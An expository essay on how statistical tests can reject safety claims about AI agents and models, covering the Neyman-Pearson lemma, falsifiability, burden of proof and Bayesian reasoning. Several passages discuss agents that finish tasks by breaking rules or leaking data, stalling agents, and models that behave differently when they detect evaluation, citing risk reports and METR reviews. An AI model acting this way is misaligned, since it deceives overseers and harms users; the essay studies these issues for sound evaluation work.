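# Rejecting safety claims about learned systems when the alternatives are not well defined

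## How a test rejects a claim, and what the alternative does in it

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote by hand. Examples include language models such as GPT and Claude, and the agents that companies build on them, which carry out a user's task over many steps by reading files, sending messages and calling other software. Reading the code of such a system is not enough to tell whether it is safe, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training has set. Developers and auditors therefore make a safety claim, a statement that the system stays within some limit on harm or failure under stated conditions, and look for evidence for or against it. The claim may form part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible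 argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

To test a safety claim statistically, the tester decides which observations would count against it, collects data, and rejects the claim if those observations turn up. In standard theory, the tester chooses these observations by comparing the claim with a stated alternative. The alternative is hard to state for a learned system because nobody can list all the ways the system might be unsafe.

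### An agent with four recorded outcomes

Suppose an agent does office work. After each run, a reviewer reads the log and records whether the agent finished the task and whether it broke a rule along the way, for instance by sending customer records to an outsider. These two yes-or-no answers give four possible outcomes.

Researchers record runs like this. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that workplace agents meet while they work, scores completion and safety separately, and 4,344 of its 4,461 unsafe runs still finished the task. Its totals imply that about 66.2% of all runs were unsafe and finished, 1.8% were unsafe and unfinished, 27.5% finished without an unsafe verdict, and 4.5% neither finished nor received an unsafe verdict. These rates are a poor forecast of ordinary office work because the benchmark is built around risks. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026)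 uses finer categories, separating correct refusals from needless ones and setting aside runs that a technical fault left without a conclusive outcome.

Now suppose the developer claims a probability for each of the four outcomes: on customers' tasks, 98% of runs finish with no rule broken, 0.5% stop short with no rule broken, 0.5% stop short after breaking a rule, and 1% finish by breaking a rule. The probabilities come from *Testing Fisher, Neyman, Pearson, and Bayes* (Christensen, 2005), where the outcomes are just the numbers 1 to 4 and don't describe an agent's runs.

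The null is the claim that a test may reject. An alternative is a rival account of how the data arise that would hold if the null were false. A test statistic is a number computed from the data that ranks results by how strongly they count against the null. In a test of 100 runs, it could be the number of runs that end with the system breaking a rule. The rejection region is the set of results, fixed in advance, that lead the tester to reject the null. In this example, it could be five or more such runs.

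The level of a rejection region is the largest probability of rejecting the null when the null is true. If the runs are independent and each has a 1% chance of ending in a rule violation, the level is 0.0034, the probability of five or more violations in 100 runs. The weaker claim "at most 1%" gives the same level, because lower rates make rejection less likely. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when a given alternative is true, so it can't be calculated without specifying the alternative. The region's power is 0.56 if the true rate is 5% and 0.98 if it is 10%.

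The p-value describes the observed result, not the rejection region. It is the probability, under the null, of a result that ranks at least as high against the null as the one observed. Four rule-breaking finishes in 100 runs have a p-value of 0.018, which is low but not low enough to reject the null at a level of 0.01.

Under these definitions, the null can be either the claim that a system is safe or the claim that it is unsafe. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests the null that the system has no serious weak spot, so rejection means that the system is not robust. In *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the null is that a language model's failure rate is at or above a tolerated limit, so rejecting it certifies the model. The level limits how often the first test wrongly finds a system not robust and how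 often the second certifies an unsafe model. The developer's safety claim about the office agent is the null, as in the first paper.

### The same claim with and without a rival

Suppose the tester observes a single run and chooses a significance level of 0.01. A real audit would need far more runs, but using one makes every quantity easy to follow.

| Outcome of the run | Probability under the claim | p-value from the claim alone | Probability under a rival | Rival divided by claim |
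|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finished, no rule broken | 0.980 | 1.00 | 0.098 | 0.1 |
| 2. Unfinished, no rule broken | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 3. Unfinished, rule broken | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 4. Finished, rule broken | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.900 | 90 |

Without the last two columns, the tester has only the claim's own probabilities and would naturally treat the least probable outcomes as the strangest. Outcomes 2 and 3 tie for least probable and have a combined probability of 0.01, so {2, 3} is the rejection region. Outcome 4 has a p-value of 0.02 and falls outside it. This is a peculiar safety test because it rejects the claim when the agent leaves a job unfinished, even if the agent broke no rule, but not when the agent finishes the job by breaking one.

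If the alternative is now revealed to be an agent trained to finish by almost any means, so that nine runs in ten end in outcome 4, the rejection region becomes {4}. Its level is still 0.01, because the claim gives outcome 4 exactly that probability. Its power against this corner-cutting agent is 0.9, compared with 0.002 for the old region {2, 3}. If we replace this invented alternative with the split in *AgentS4D*, {4} still has much higher power, about 0.66 compared with 0.06 for {2, 3}.

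So we cannot use the level to choose between the two regions. Neyman and Pearson (1933) illustrated this in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* with a diagram of four differently shaped regions, all with the same probability under the null. All four would wrongly reject a true hypothesis equally often, so we can choose between them only by comparing how often each would miss a particular alternative.

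The rule for picking the best region is the Neyman-Pearson lemma. In words: among all tests with the same level, the one with the most power against a given alternative rejects on those results that the alternative makes most probable relative to the null. Write p₀(x) for the probability of result x under the null and p₁(x) for its probability under the alternative. The best region then consists of the results with

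p₁(x) / p₀(x) ≥ k,

where the tester sets the constant k so that the region has the chosen level. The ratio on the left is the likelihood ratio, and the last column of the table lists it.

The proof replaces part of the region that the lemma picks with results outside it that have the same total probability under the null. Every result removed has a ratio of at least k and every result added has a ratio below k, so the swap lowers the region's probability under the alternative. For example, replacing {4} with {2, 3} removes and adds 0.01 under the null, but under the alternative it removes 0.900 and adds 0.002.

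The lemma covers one fully specified null and one fully specified alternative, and the best region may change if the alternative does. Suppose the tester is worried about an agent that stalls, which produces the four outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The ratios for outcomes 2 and 3 are now 40 and the ratio for outcome 4 is only 10, so {2, 3} becomes the best region at level 0.01. A tester who worries about both faults has no single best region. Neyman and Pearson found the same difficulty in a much simpler problem, testing whether the average of a bell-shaped population has a stated value. The best test rejects on high sample averages if the true average can only be higher than that value, and on low ones if it can only be lower. If it could be either, no single region is best, and they wrote that "some further principle must be introduced".

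A test can give odd results even when the alternative is well specified. At level 0.02, the best rejection region against the corner-cutting agent is {2, 3, 4}. The test now rejects the claim in favour of the rival on outcomes 2 and 3, although each is five times more probable under the claim. Christensen regards this as a defect of the method, because the small fixed level drives the decision even where the data favour the claim.

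### One hypothesis or two

People tested single hypotheses before there was a theory of alternatives. Lehmann (1992), in *Introduction to Neyman and Pearson (1933)*, writes that nineteenth-century testers chose their statistics on intuitive grounds. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who made significance tests a routine tool of science from the 1920s, used only one hypothesis. He worked out what it predicted and asked whether the data were too improbable for it to be credible. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added a second hypothesis because they wanted a rule of behaviour that would rarely reject a true null hypothesis or keep a false one over a long run of use. The probability of keeping a false null is not definite until one specifies what is true instead.

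Scholars disagree about how deep the difference goes. Neyman himself said he did not see one. Mayo's blog post *Neyman* reproduces a 1976 abstract in which Neyman uses "test of significance" and "test of a statistical hypothesis" interchangeably. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, grants that the two camps differ in philosophy but argues that their theories complement each other in practice. Christensen holds that the tests serve different purposes, Fisher's to check whether a model fits and Neyman and Pearson's to decide between two models. Christensen's reading seems more useful for the office agent, because the two tests there have the same null and the same level of 0.01 but never both reject on the same outcome.

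Fisher gave alternatives some role in testing. He advised experimenters to pick statistics sensitive to the faults they had reason to suspect. But such a suspicion is much less than the lemma requires, and philosophers and statisticians still disagree about whether it is enough to justify a rejection.

### Four ways an alternative can be ill defined

The lemma needs a probability for every possible result under the alternative. With learned systems, the tester may be unable to supply these probabilities, or may find that they don't help. The reasons are different enough to treat separately.

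Often no list of failures exists. Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs, making up at least some minimum share of use, on which the system's average score falls below a required threshold. Their null is that no such subgroup exists, and the alternative is that at least one does. The subgroup could be contracts in Portuguese, requests that arrive after a long and friendly conversation, or something no auditor has thought of. This alternative is mathematically precise, but it does not specify p₁(x) because it leaves open which inputs fail and how badly.

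In other cases, researchers have named the possible failures but not assigned them probabilities. Asif and colleagues test agents with 22 families of attack across 35 scenarios, and describe each family by features such as where the hostile influence enters and how it works. This catalogue is a good guide to what to try, but it doesn't give the probability of each outcome for an agent with a given weakness, or the probability that the agent has that weakness.

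The second gap matters even when someone has filled the first. The corner-cutting agent and the stalling agent are both fully specified, and an auditor can average them, weighting each by how probable its fault is. If stalling has more than about 75% of the weight, {2, 3} has more power against the average. Below that, {4} has more. Two auditors with the same list of faults could therefore choose regions with no outcome in common, only because they weight the faults differently. Christensen is content to use such weights, as Bayesian statisticians do, though he concedes that the main objection to them is that they have no clear source.

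An alternative can also be so wide that it excludes nothing. "The agent is unsafe in some way" may cover every possible set of probabilities for the four outcomes. Whatever the run produces, some member of the class gives that result probability 1, so no result can count against the class as a whole. Neyman and Pearson's fallback for cases with many alternatives is to divide the probability of the result under the null by the highest probability that any admissible hypothesis gives it, and to reject the null when the quotient is small. If every distribution is admissible, that highest probability is always 1. The quotient is then the probability of the result under the null, so the alternative no longer affects the calculation, and the region at level 0.01 is again {2, 3}.

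Last, the alternative may be perfectly definite and predict the same observations as the claim. Feng and colleagues give a clean case. They use one language model to judge whether another has failed, and the judge makes mistakes. The share of responses it flags equals

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × failure rate,

where TPR is the probability that it flags a real failure and FPR the probability that it flags a sound response. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a failure rate of 1% produces flags on 10.8% of responses and a failure rate of 25% produces flags on 30%, so enough data will tell the two apart. If TPR and FPR are both 0.3, the judge flags 30% of responses at either failure rate. The likelihood ratio is 1 for every result, and no region built on the flags has more power than its level. Collecting more flags does not help; the tester needs a different kind of observation. The same holds for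 an agent that breaks rules only in situations the test never includes.

A tester in any of these positions knows what the claim predicts but has no ratio for choosing a rejection region. Is the tester still justified in rejecting the claim? If so, which results should lead to rejection, given that {2, 3} and {4} have the same level but mean very different things for the agent's users? Is the choice between them arbitrary, or can one auditor give another a reason to accept it?

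## Stating a safety claim so that an observation could reject it

"The model is safe" is compatible with any logs an auditor could collect, because the developer hasn't said which harms count, on which inputs, or how rare they have to be. To test the claim, someone must make it specific enough that some possible result would count against it. The table gives five candidate claims about the office agent, with invented limits.

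| Claim | What would reject it | Is the alternative well defined? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never leaks customer records on 500 listed requests | One leak | Partly: at least one request can cause a leak, with unknown probability |
| It breaks a rule on at most 1% of customers' tasks | More rule-breaking runs than a 1% rate would plausibly produce | Yes: a rate above 1%, and power follows for each such rate |
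| No group making up at least 5% of tasks has a failure rate above 3% | Too many failures within one such group | Partly: some group fails, but which one and how badly stays open |
| It behaves like the version the customer has already approved | A difference in outcomes too large to put down to chance | Barely: any difference at all, including an improvement |
| It has safe aims | Nothing, until someone states what safe aims rule out | Sometimes, but it may predict the same behaviour as the claim |

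### One counterexample, or a convention

The claim about the 500 requests covers every run on every request, so a single leak is enough to reject it, without a significance level. The tester must still be sure that the leak happened. Genin (2022), in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, uses "all ravens are black" as a standard example of a refutable claim, and notes that the example assumes an observer who never mistakes a black raven for a non-black one. Automated judges of the kind that Feng and colleagues study do make such mistakes, so a flag from one of them isn't a counterexample until somebody has checked the log.

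No result contradicts a claim about a rate outright. Even if the agent broke a rule in all of 299 runs, that result would have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁹⁸ at a rate of 1%, which is not zero. Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, saw this problem in every theory that predicts only probabilities. In a passage that Genin quotes, Popper concluded that people can refute such a theory "only through a methodological decision to regard highly improbable events as ruled out". He was reluctant to say how improbable an event must be before people regard it as ruled out.

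The level expresses that decision as a number. At a level of 0.05, a tester with 299 independent runs would reject "at most 1%" after seven or more failures, because a system that fails 1% of the time would fail that often with probability 0.032. Six failures would not be enough, because the probability of six or more is 0.082. A tester who chose a level of 0.10 would reject the claim after six, and neither tester could show from the data that the other was wrong.

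### Which claims about rates a test can reject

Genin leaves the threshold for rejection open and asks which hypotheses a test could reject at any threshold. He defines a hypothesis as falsifiable if, for every level α above zero, there is a testing method that meets two conditions. When the hypothesis is true, the probability that the method rejects it is at most α at every sample size. When the hypothesis is false, that probability approaches 1 as the sample grows.

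Genin shows that, under weak technical conditions, the hypotheses that meet this definition are exactly the closed sets of probability distributions. A set is closed if it contains every distribution that its members come arbitrarily close to. "The failure rate is at most 1%" is closed because it includes 1%, the limit that rates such as 0.9%, 0.99% and 0.999% approach. "The failure rate is below 1%" isn't closed, because it excludes that limit. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the second claim is false, but rates just under 1% produce almost the same data, so any test that rarely rejects the claim at those rates will rarely reject it at 1% either.

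The same reasoning has consequences that matter, even though no customer cares about the difference between 1% and 0.9999%. In Genin's example, a test can reject "the coin is fair" but not "the coin is biased", because a biased coin can be arbitrarily close to fair. Similarly, a test can reject "the agent never leaks" but not "the agent leaks at some rate above zero", because a critic can always name a rate too small for the developer's clean runs to rule out. A test can reject either "at most 1%" or "1% or more", because both claims are closed.

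Genin adds the requirement that if a claim is false, a larger sample should make rejection more probable. Standard tests, including the test of "at most 1%", don't always meet this requirement. With 329 runs, that test rejects the claim at seven or more failures, and it has a 0.49 probability of doing so for a system that fails 2% of the time. With 330 runs, the probability of seven or more failures at the 1% limit is just above 0.05, so the threshold rises to eight and the probability of rejecting the claim for the same system drops to 0.34. Genin proves that every falsifiable hypothesis has a test for which such drops never exceed α, so an auditor can keep them within that bound by choosing the thresholds for different sample sizes together.

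### Groups of inputs and approved baselines

A low average failure rate can hide a high rate on one kind of task. Suppose that 5% of customers' tasks involve contracts in Portuguese, and that the agent breaks a rule on 10% of those tasks but on only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.975%, so the claim "at most 1%" is true, even though customers with Portuguese contracts get a much worse system. A random sample of 299 tasks would include about 15 involving these contracts, and the agent would break a rule on one or two of them.

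The claim that no sizeable group has a failure rate above 3% is false here, and a tester who suspected Portuguese contracts in advance could reject it by checking a hundred of them. Seven or more failures would reject the claim at the 0.05 level, and the agent would produce at least that many with probability 0.88. The difficulty is knowing which group to suspect. Genin shows that joining falsifiable claims with "and", even infinitely many of them, gives another falsifiable claim. "Every group meets the standard" has that form if each group's claim is falsifiable. "Some group falls below the standard" joins its parts with "or", and Genin's guarantee for "or" covers only finitely many parts. So when nobody can list the groups, an auditor may refute the claim that all are sound by finding one that isn't, but may have no way to refute the claim that a bad one exists.

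A falsifiable claim may also take a very long time to falsify. Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, distinguishes claims that observation can eventually refute from claims with a limit on how many observations a possible refutation takes. One of his examples amounts to the claim that every even-numbered observation is 0, while odd-numbered ones can be anything. Anyone who can choose an even-numbered observation has a decisive test at once, but an observer who sees only odd-numbered ones will never see a result that could contradict the claim. An auditor whose test set contains no Portuguese is in the same position as that observer, and collecting more English contracts won't change that.

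Comparing the agent with an approved version doesn't require a list of dangers, so it is attractive when no list exists. The null hypothesis is that both versions produce the four outcomes with the same probabilities. Like "the coin is fair", it is falsifiable, but rejecting it shows only that the two versions differ. A new version that breaks fewer rules but leaves more tasks unfinished would fail the test, even though the customer might well prefer it. And if the approved version had a fault, a new version with the same fault could still satisfy the claim.

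A developer cannot prove that two versions behave identically, because data cannot reject the opposite claim, that they differ by some amount, just as it cannot reject "the coin is biased". The developer has to allow a margin. Data can reject the claim "The new version breaks rules at a rate at least half a percentage point higher than the old one", and rejecting it supports a conclusion a customer can use, that any increase is smaller than half a percentage point.

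### Claims that no observation can refute

Critics of a system can make untestable claims too. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the fact that people want a secure system to avoid bad outcomes indefinitely. A bad outcome shows that the system wasn't secure. But nobody can observe that a bad outcome will never come, so no observation can establish that a system is secure or refute a critic's claim that it is insecure.

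Suppose a human must approve every message the office agent sends. One leak from an agent under this rule would refute the claim "approval is sufficient to prevent leaks". The claim "approval is necessary to prevent leaks" means that every agent without approval will leak sooner or later. Refuting it would require an agent that lacks approval and never leaks, and no observation can show that an agent will never leak. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

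He concludes that errors accumulate in one direction, because new evidence can add a safeguard to the list of things a system must have but can never remove one. Claims of sufficiency don't have this problem. A leak that got past a human reviewer would force the developer to narrow the claim, perhaps to messages short enough for the reviewer to read in full. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends using counterexamples to refine security claims in general.

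Weakening "necessary" to "helpful" isn't enough to make the claim testable. Herley gives several reasons why people may keep believing in a safeguard after finding equal outcomes with and without it. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier way in. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a meaningful comparison would probably need millions of users over several years. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the safeguard should make an observable difference, and accepting that it does not help under those conditions if no difference appears.

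Herley's argument concerns what will ever happen, and it is much weaker against claims about rates. With enough runs without a leak, a tester can reject the claim that "agents without approval leak on at least 1% of these tasks" at whatever significance level the tester has chosen. But this claim covers only the kind of task the tester samples, under the conditions of the test, and not the indefinite future.

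### Who has to prove what

When a claim states a rate, either side of a dispute can serve as the null hypothesis. Here are the results of testing each null at the 0.05 level with 299 independent runs.

| Failures in 299 runs | Null: the rate is at most 1% | Null: the rate is 1% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not rejected | Rejected |
| 1 to 6 | Not rejected | Not rejected |
| 7 or more | Rejected | Not rejected |

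The top row uses 299 runs because a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 0.0495 probability of completing them all without a failure. With 298 runs, the probability would be just above 0.05. If the limit is 0.1%, the same zero-failure test needs 2,995 runs.

When there are between one and six failures, the verdict depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. Given the same log, a regulator who presumes safety lets the agent run, and one who presumes danger holds it back. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, falls in this range 78% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 2% does so 61% of the time. An auditor can test both nulls on the same data, as also happens in adaptive auditing, but someone still has to decide what to do when neither test rejects.

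Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They turn this claim into a one-sided test of whether k successes in n independent trials justify concluding that the true success rate is below a threshold p₀. The null hypothesis is a rate of p₀ or more, and the alternative is any lower rate. This alternative is well defined, and the tester can calculate the test's power at each rate it includes. The paper derives exact tests, power curves, and a sequential procedure that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

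Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of capabilities. Someone who tests 20 capabilities and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring any of them absent would test each at 0.0025. At a threshold of 1%, this raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

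Showing that a rate has fallen is harder than it looks when harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers an evaluation of 520 prompts that turns up no harm, and asks how well this separates an elevated harm rate of 0.1% from an acceptable one of 0.05%. The probability of no harm under the elevated rate, divided by its probability under the acceptable rate, is

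[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

Someone who had thought the two rates equally probable would still give the elevated one a probability of about 44%. Reducing the ratio to 0.05 would take 5,987 clean prompts. The 2,995 clean prompts that reject "0.1% or more" reduce it only to 0.22, because a system with a failure rate of 0.05% would also often fail at least once in that many prompts.

The arithmetic is also useful only if the test tasks are the right ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that evaluators usually test dangerous capabilities on proxy tasks, which are simpler stand-ins for the real tasks. When these tests find no dangerous capability, the result supports a claim about real danger only if the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats and drawn out everything the system can do, and if a system that fails the proxy can't succeed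 at the real task by some other route. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly says that confidence in an argument that a system is too weak to be dangerous should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and regulators to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Herley worries about the opposite abuse, in which people make irrefutable claims of danger and treat them as true by default. The two positions are compatible if developers must reject a null hypothesis that data could reject. With 299 clean runs, a developer can show that fewer than 1% of these tasks go wrong. No developer can show that nothing will go wrong, so a regulator who demands this has in effect banned the system. For severe and irreversible harms, presuming danger seems right, because one to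 six failures in those runs would then hold the system back.

### Claims about aims

Developers sometimes want to claim not just that a model behaves well but that it has safe aims, and will therefore behave well in situations nobody has tested. Bad behaviour in a test is some evidence against this claim but doesn't refute it, since a system with safe aims can make mistakes. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, but for a different reason.

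Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about what good behaviour can establish. It has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the system only on a finite set of interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses.
- The hypotheses about the system's aims include some under which its responses depend on a signal correlated with being evaluated, such as regularities in how test prompts look.
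- There are two different hypotheses under which the system responds identically on all the evaluated histories but differently on others.

The conclusion is that no behavioural test confined to the evaluated histories can distinguish those two hypotheses.

The probability of a recorded history is a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and of the system's responses to them, averaged over the signal. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses at every step, so every possible dataset has the same probability under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, as it was for the judge that flagged sound and faulty responses equally often.

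The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and follows from it whether or not the system can recognise a test. Recognition matters because it makes the assumption much more plausible. If the system could not recognise tests, an evaluator could hope to learn how it behaves in use by sampling real tasks. But a system that picks up signs of testing could do a sampled task well and then do the same task badly in use.

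Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit. Behavioural tests can still find violations and show how a system behaves in the tested setting. Knowledge that constrains behaviour outside the test could separate the two hypotheses. Evidence about the system's internal workings might also separate them, although linking internal features to aims is an open problem.

He also derives a bound on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, then

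V ≤ √(2I),

where I measures how much the signal reveals about whether a run is a test. If tests and real runs are equally common, I goes from 0, when the signal reveals nothing, to about 0.69, when it gives the test away completely. For the bound to guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, I has to be 0.00005 or less. So disguising tests helps in principle, but the disguise would have to be nearly perfect to carry a claim about a 1% failure rate from the test to real use.

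### Two claims from one developer

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has made claims of both kinds. In a sabotage risk report of February 2026, it wrote that it did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risk of sabotage, and it rated the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". The statement about goals is a claim about aims, and as worded it doesn't specify any result that would overturn it. A later Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section headed "Observations that could change our risk assessment". A developer could sensibly use such a section to commit in advance to which results would overturn its claims.

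METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but thought several subclaims were weak and needed more analysis and experiments. It saw a risk that the model's awareness of being evaluated had weakened the results, and noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the alignment assessment had missed.

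In an earlier review, from October 2025, METR said that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in the evaluations. This is a rival hypothesis of the kind that Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes. METR considered it unlikely because of experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Both reasons are reasonable, but the second gets weaker as models become more capable.

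Anthropic's other claim is about speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company, in its August 2026 Risk Report, acknowledged that AI assistance had made its internal AI research significantly faster, but claimed that the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Because this threshold is explicit, good evidence of a twofold or greater speed-up would overturn the claim. The subject is contentious, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI-automated research and development was very low.

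Even when the bar is clear, it can be hard to measure whether it has been met. Nobody can observe the same research being done without AI, so Anthropic has to estimate the speed-up indirectly. It also lowered its confidence in the August assessment because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate and no longer registered further gains in ability. Such an evaluation may be unable to reject the claim even if the claim has become false.

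## Whether to reject a claim when no rival is on offer

An auditor who gets a result that a safety claim makes very improbable will want to reject the claim. Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the auditor may do so without saying what might be true instead. The dispute concerns claims that predict only probabilities, not claims that a single counterexample can refute, such as "the agent never leaks on these 500 requests".

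### Every log is improbable

Suppose an agent fails on exactly 1% of tasks, as its developer claims, and an auditor logs the result of each of 299 independent runs. The probability of exactly three failures is 0.23, so that total would be unremarkable. But the log also shows which runs failed, and any particular log with three failures has a probability of about 1 in 20 million. Even the most probable log, with no failures, has a probability just under 0.05. An auditor who rejected the claim whenever the log's probability was below 0.05 would therefore reject this true claim every time.

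The philosopher Elliott Sober makes the same point with a roulette wheel in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*. In 3,800 spins, a sound wheel with 38 slots should land on double zero about 100 times. Even if it lands there exactly 100 times, the particular sequence of double zeros and other results has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰¹. By the rule of logic called modus tollens, a theory is false if it implies that something won't happen and the thing happens. Sober concludes that this rule has no probabilistic version. If a theory implies only that something is improbable, and it happens, it doesn't follow that the theory is false or even improbable.

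Sober also rejects a weaker rule, that an improbable result must count at least a little against the theory. He borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet fetches one of his employer's urns, and the employer wants to test the hypothesis that 2% of its balls are white. He draws one ball and it is white, which is improbable under the hypothesis. But if the only other urn in the house has 0.0001% white balls, the draw is 20,000 times more probable under the hypothesis than under its rival, so it is strong evidence for the hypothesis.

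On this view, evidence is always comparative. A result is not evidence against a claim until someone has named another hypothesis and worked out how probable the result is under it. Sober links this idea to the law of likelihood, which *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) credits to the philosopher Ian Hacking. According to this law, data are better evidence for one hypothesis than for another if they are more probable under the first.

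Hacking built a rule for rejection on the same foundation. In *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), he holds that a tester should reject a hypothesis if and only if some rival is much better supported, with "much better" defined by a critical ratio of likelihoods. Suppose an auditor sets that ratio at 20, and the office agent finishes a task by breaking a rule. This outcome is 90 times more probable for the corner-cutting agent than under the developer's claim, but only 10 times more probable for the stalling agent. The auditor rejects the claim if corner-cutting is among the rivals considered, and keeps it if stalling is the only one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo mentions in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?* (1992) that Hacking later came to doubt that the likelihood ratio is the right measure of support.

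### What "the claim is false" predicts

Bayesian statisticians can state the problem in terms of belief. They give the claim a prior, its probability before they see the data, and use Bayes' rule to turn this into a posterior, its probability afterwards. Suppose an auditor gives the developer's four probabilities for the office agent a prior of 0.9, and then observes one run that finishes by breaking a rule. The claim gives this outcome a probability of 0.01. Write q for its probability if the claim is false. Then

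posterior = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × q).

The value of q is hard to calculate because "the claim is false" is a catch-all hypothesis, which covers corner-cutting, stalling and every fault that nobody has thought of. The auditor would have to list all of these, weight each by how probable it is, and average their predictions. The table shows how much depends on that value.

| If the claim is false, the agent | q | Posterior of the claim |
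|---|---|---|
| always finishes by breaking a rule | 1 | 0.083 |
| cuts corners, as in the earlier example | 0.9 | 0.091 |
| finishes by breaking a rule half the time | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| stalls, as in the earlier example | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| finishes by breaking a rule half as often as claimed | 0.005 | 0.95 |

So the same run can cut the auditor's confidence from 0.9 to 0.15 or raise it to 0.95. In the bottom row, the broken rule makes the auditor more confident in the developer's claim because the claim specifies exact probabilities. It is therefore also false if the agent is safer than the developer said, and a safer agent would have been less likely to break the rule.

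Without a value for q, the auditor can still use the top row. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the posterior cannot fall below 0.083. This floor would be lower if the result were less probable under the claim. At a probability of 0.0001, for instance, it would be about 0.0009. A low floor allows the auditor to disbelieve the claim but doesn't require it, because the result might be even less probable under the catch-all, in which case the posterior could still be close to 1.

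The claim "At most 1% of runs finish by breaking a rule" is false only if the rate is higher, and a higher rate makes every such run more probable than the claim allows. An auditor who gives this claim a probability of 0.9 must therefore lower that probability after seeing a run finish by breaking a rule, though the auditor still can't say by how much. This is a good reason to prefer claims that say "at most" to claims that give exact probabilities.

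This repair works only if the runs are independent and share one fixed rate, and nobody can list all the ways that might be wrong. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, think Bayesians are always in this position, because however many models a statistician writes down, there are others nobody has thought of. They add that including a "none of the above" hypothesis would generally change the posterior substantially, even if someone could calculate its prediction, so it is more than a small technical fix.

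If an auditor leaves out unspecified alternatives, Bayes' rule can strongly favour a hypothesis that fits the data badly. Suppose the auditor considers only two hypotheses, giving the developer's claim a prior of 0.9 and the hypothesis that the agent stalls a prior of 0.1. Ten runs in a row then finish by breaking a rule. Bayes' rule gives odds of more than a billion to one in favour of stalling, although the agent hasn't stalled once and a stalling agent would produce those ten runs with a probability of only 1 in 10 billion. Stalling comes out ahead only because the developer's claim fits the runs even worse, and the auditor can't tell from the odds that both fit badly.

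### The case for rejecting anyway

Fisher offered a justification for rejecting a hypothesis without comparing it to a rival. If a theory makes the observed result very improbable, then either something exceptionally rare has happened or the theory is false. Sober quotes this disjunction and accepts it, but argues that it provides no evidence against the theory, since an auditor could say the same after any log.

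Defenders of significance tests can answer that the p-value is based on a test statistic, such as the number of failures, and not on the probability of the exact log. The test rejects "at most 1%" if there are seven or more failures in 299 runs. If the claim is true, the logs with that many failures are improbable even when taken together, so the auditor could not make the same objection to the claim after most logs. Mayo, in *Rejecting Statistical Significance Tests*, takes a low p-value to mean that if the null hypothesis were adequate, the test would very probably have produced a result that fitted it better.

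This seems a good answer to the argument from long logs, but it depends on choosing a good test statistic. *A New Start*, a thesis chapter on the definition of randomness, considers a tester who tosses a coin 1,000 times and decides in advance to reject "the coin is fair" if exactly 500 tosses come up heads. A fair coin has a 0.025 probability of doing this, so the test has an acceptable significance level. But the test is silly because every biased coin is even less likely to produce exactly 500 heads.

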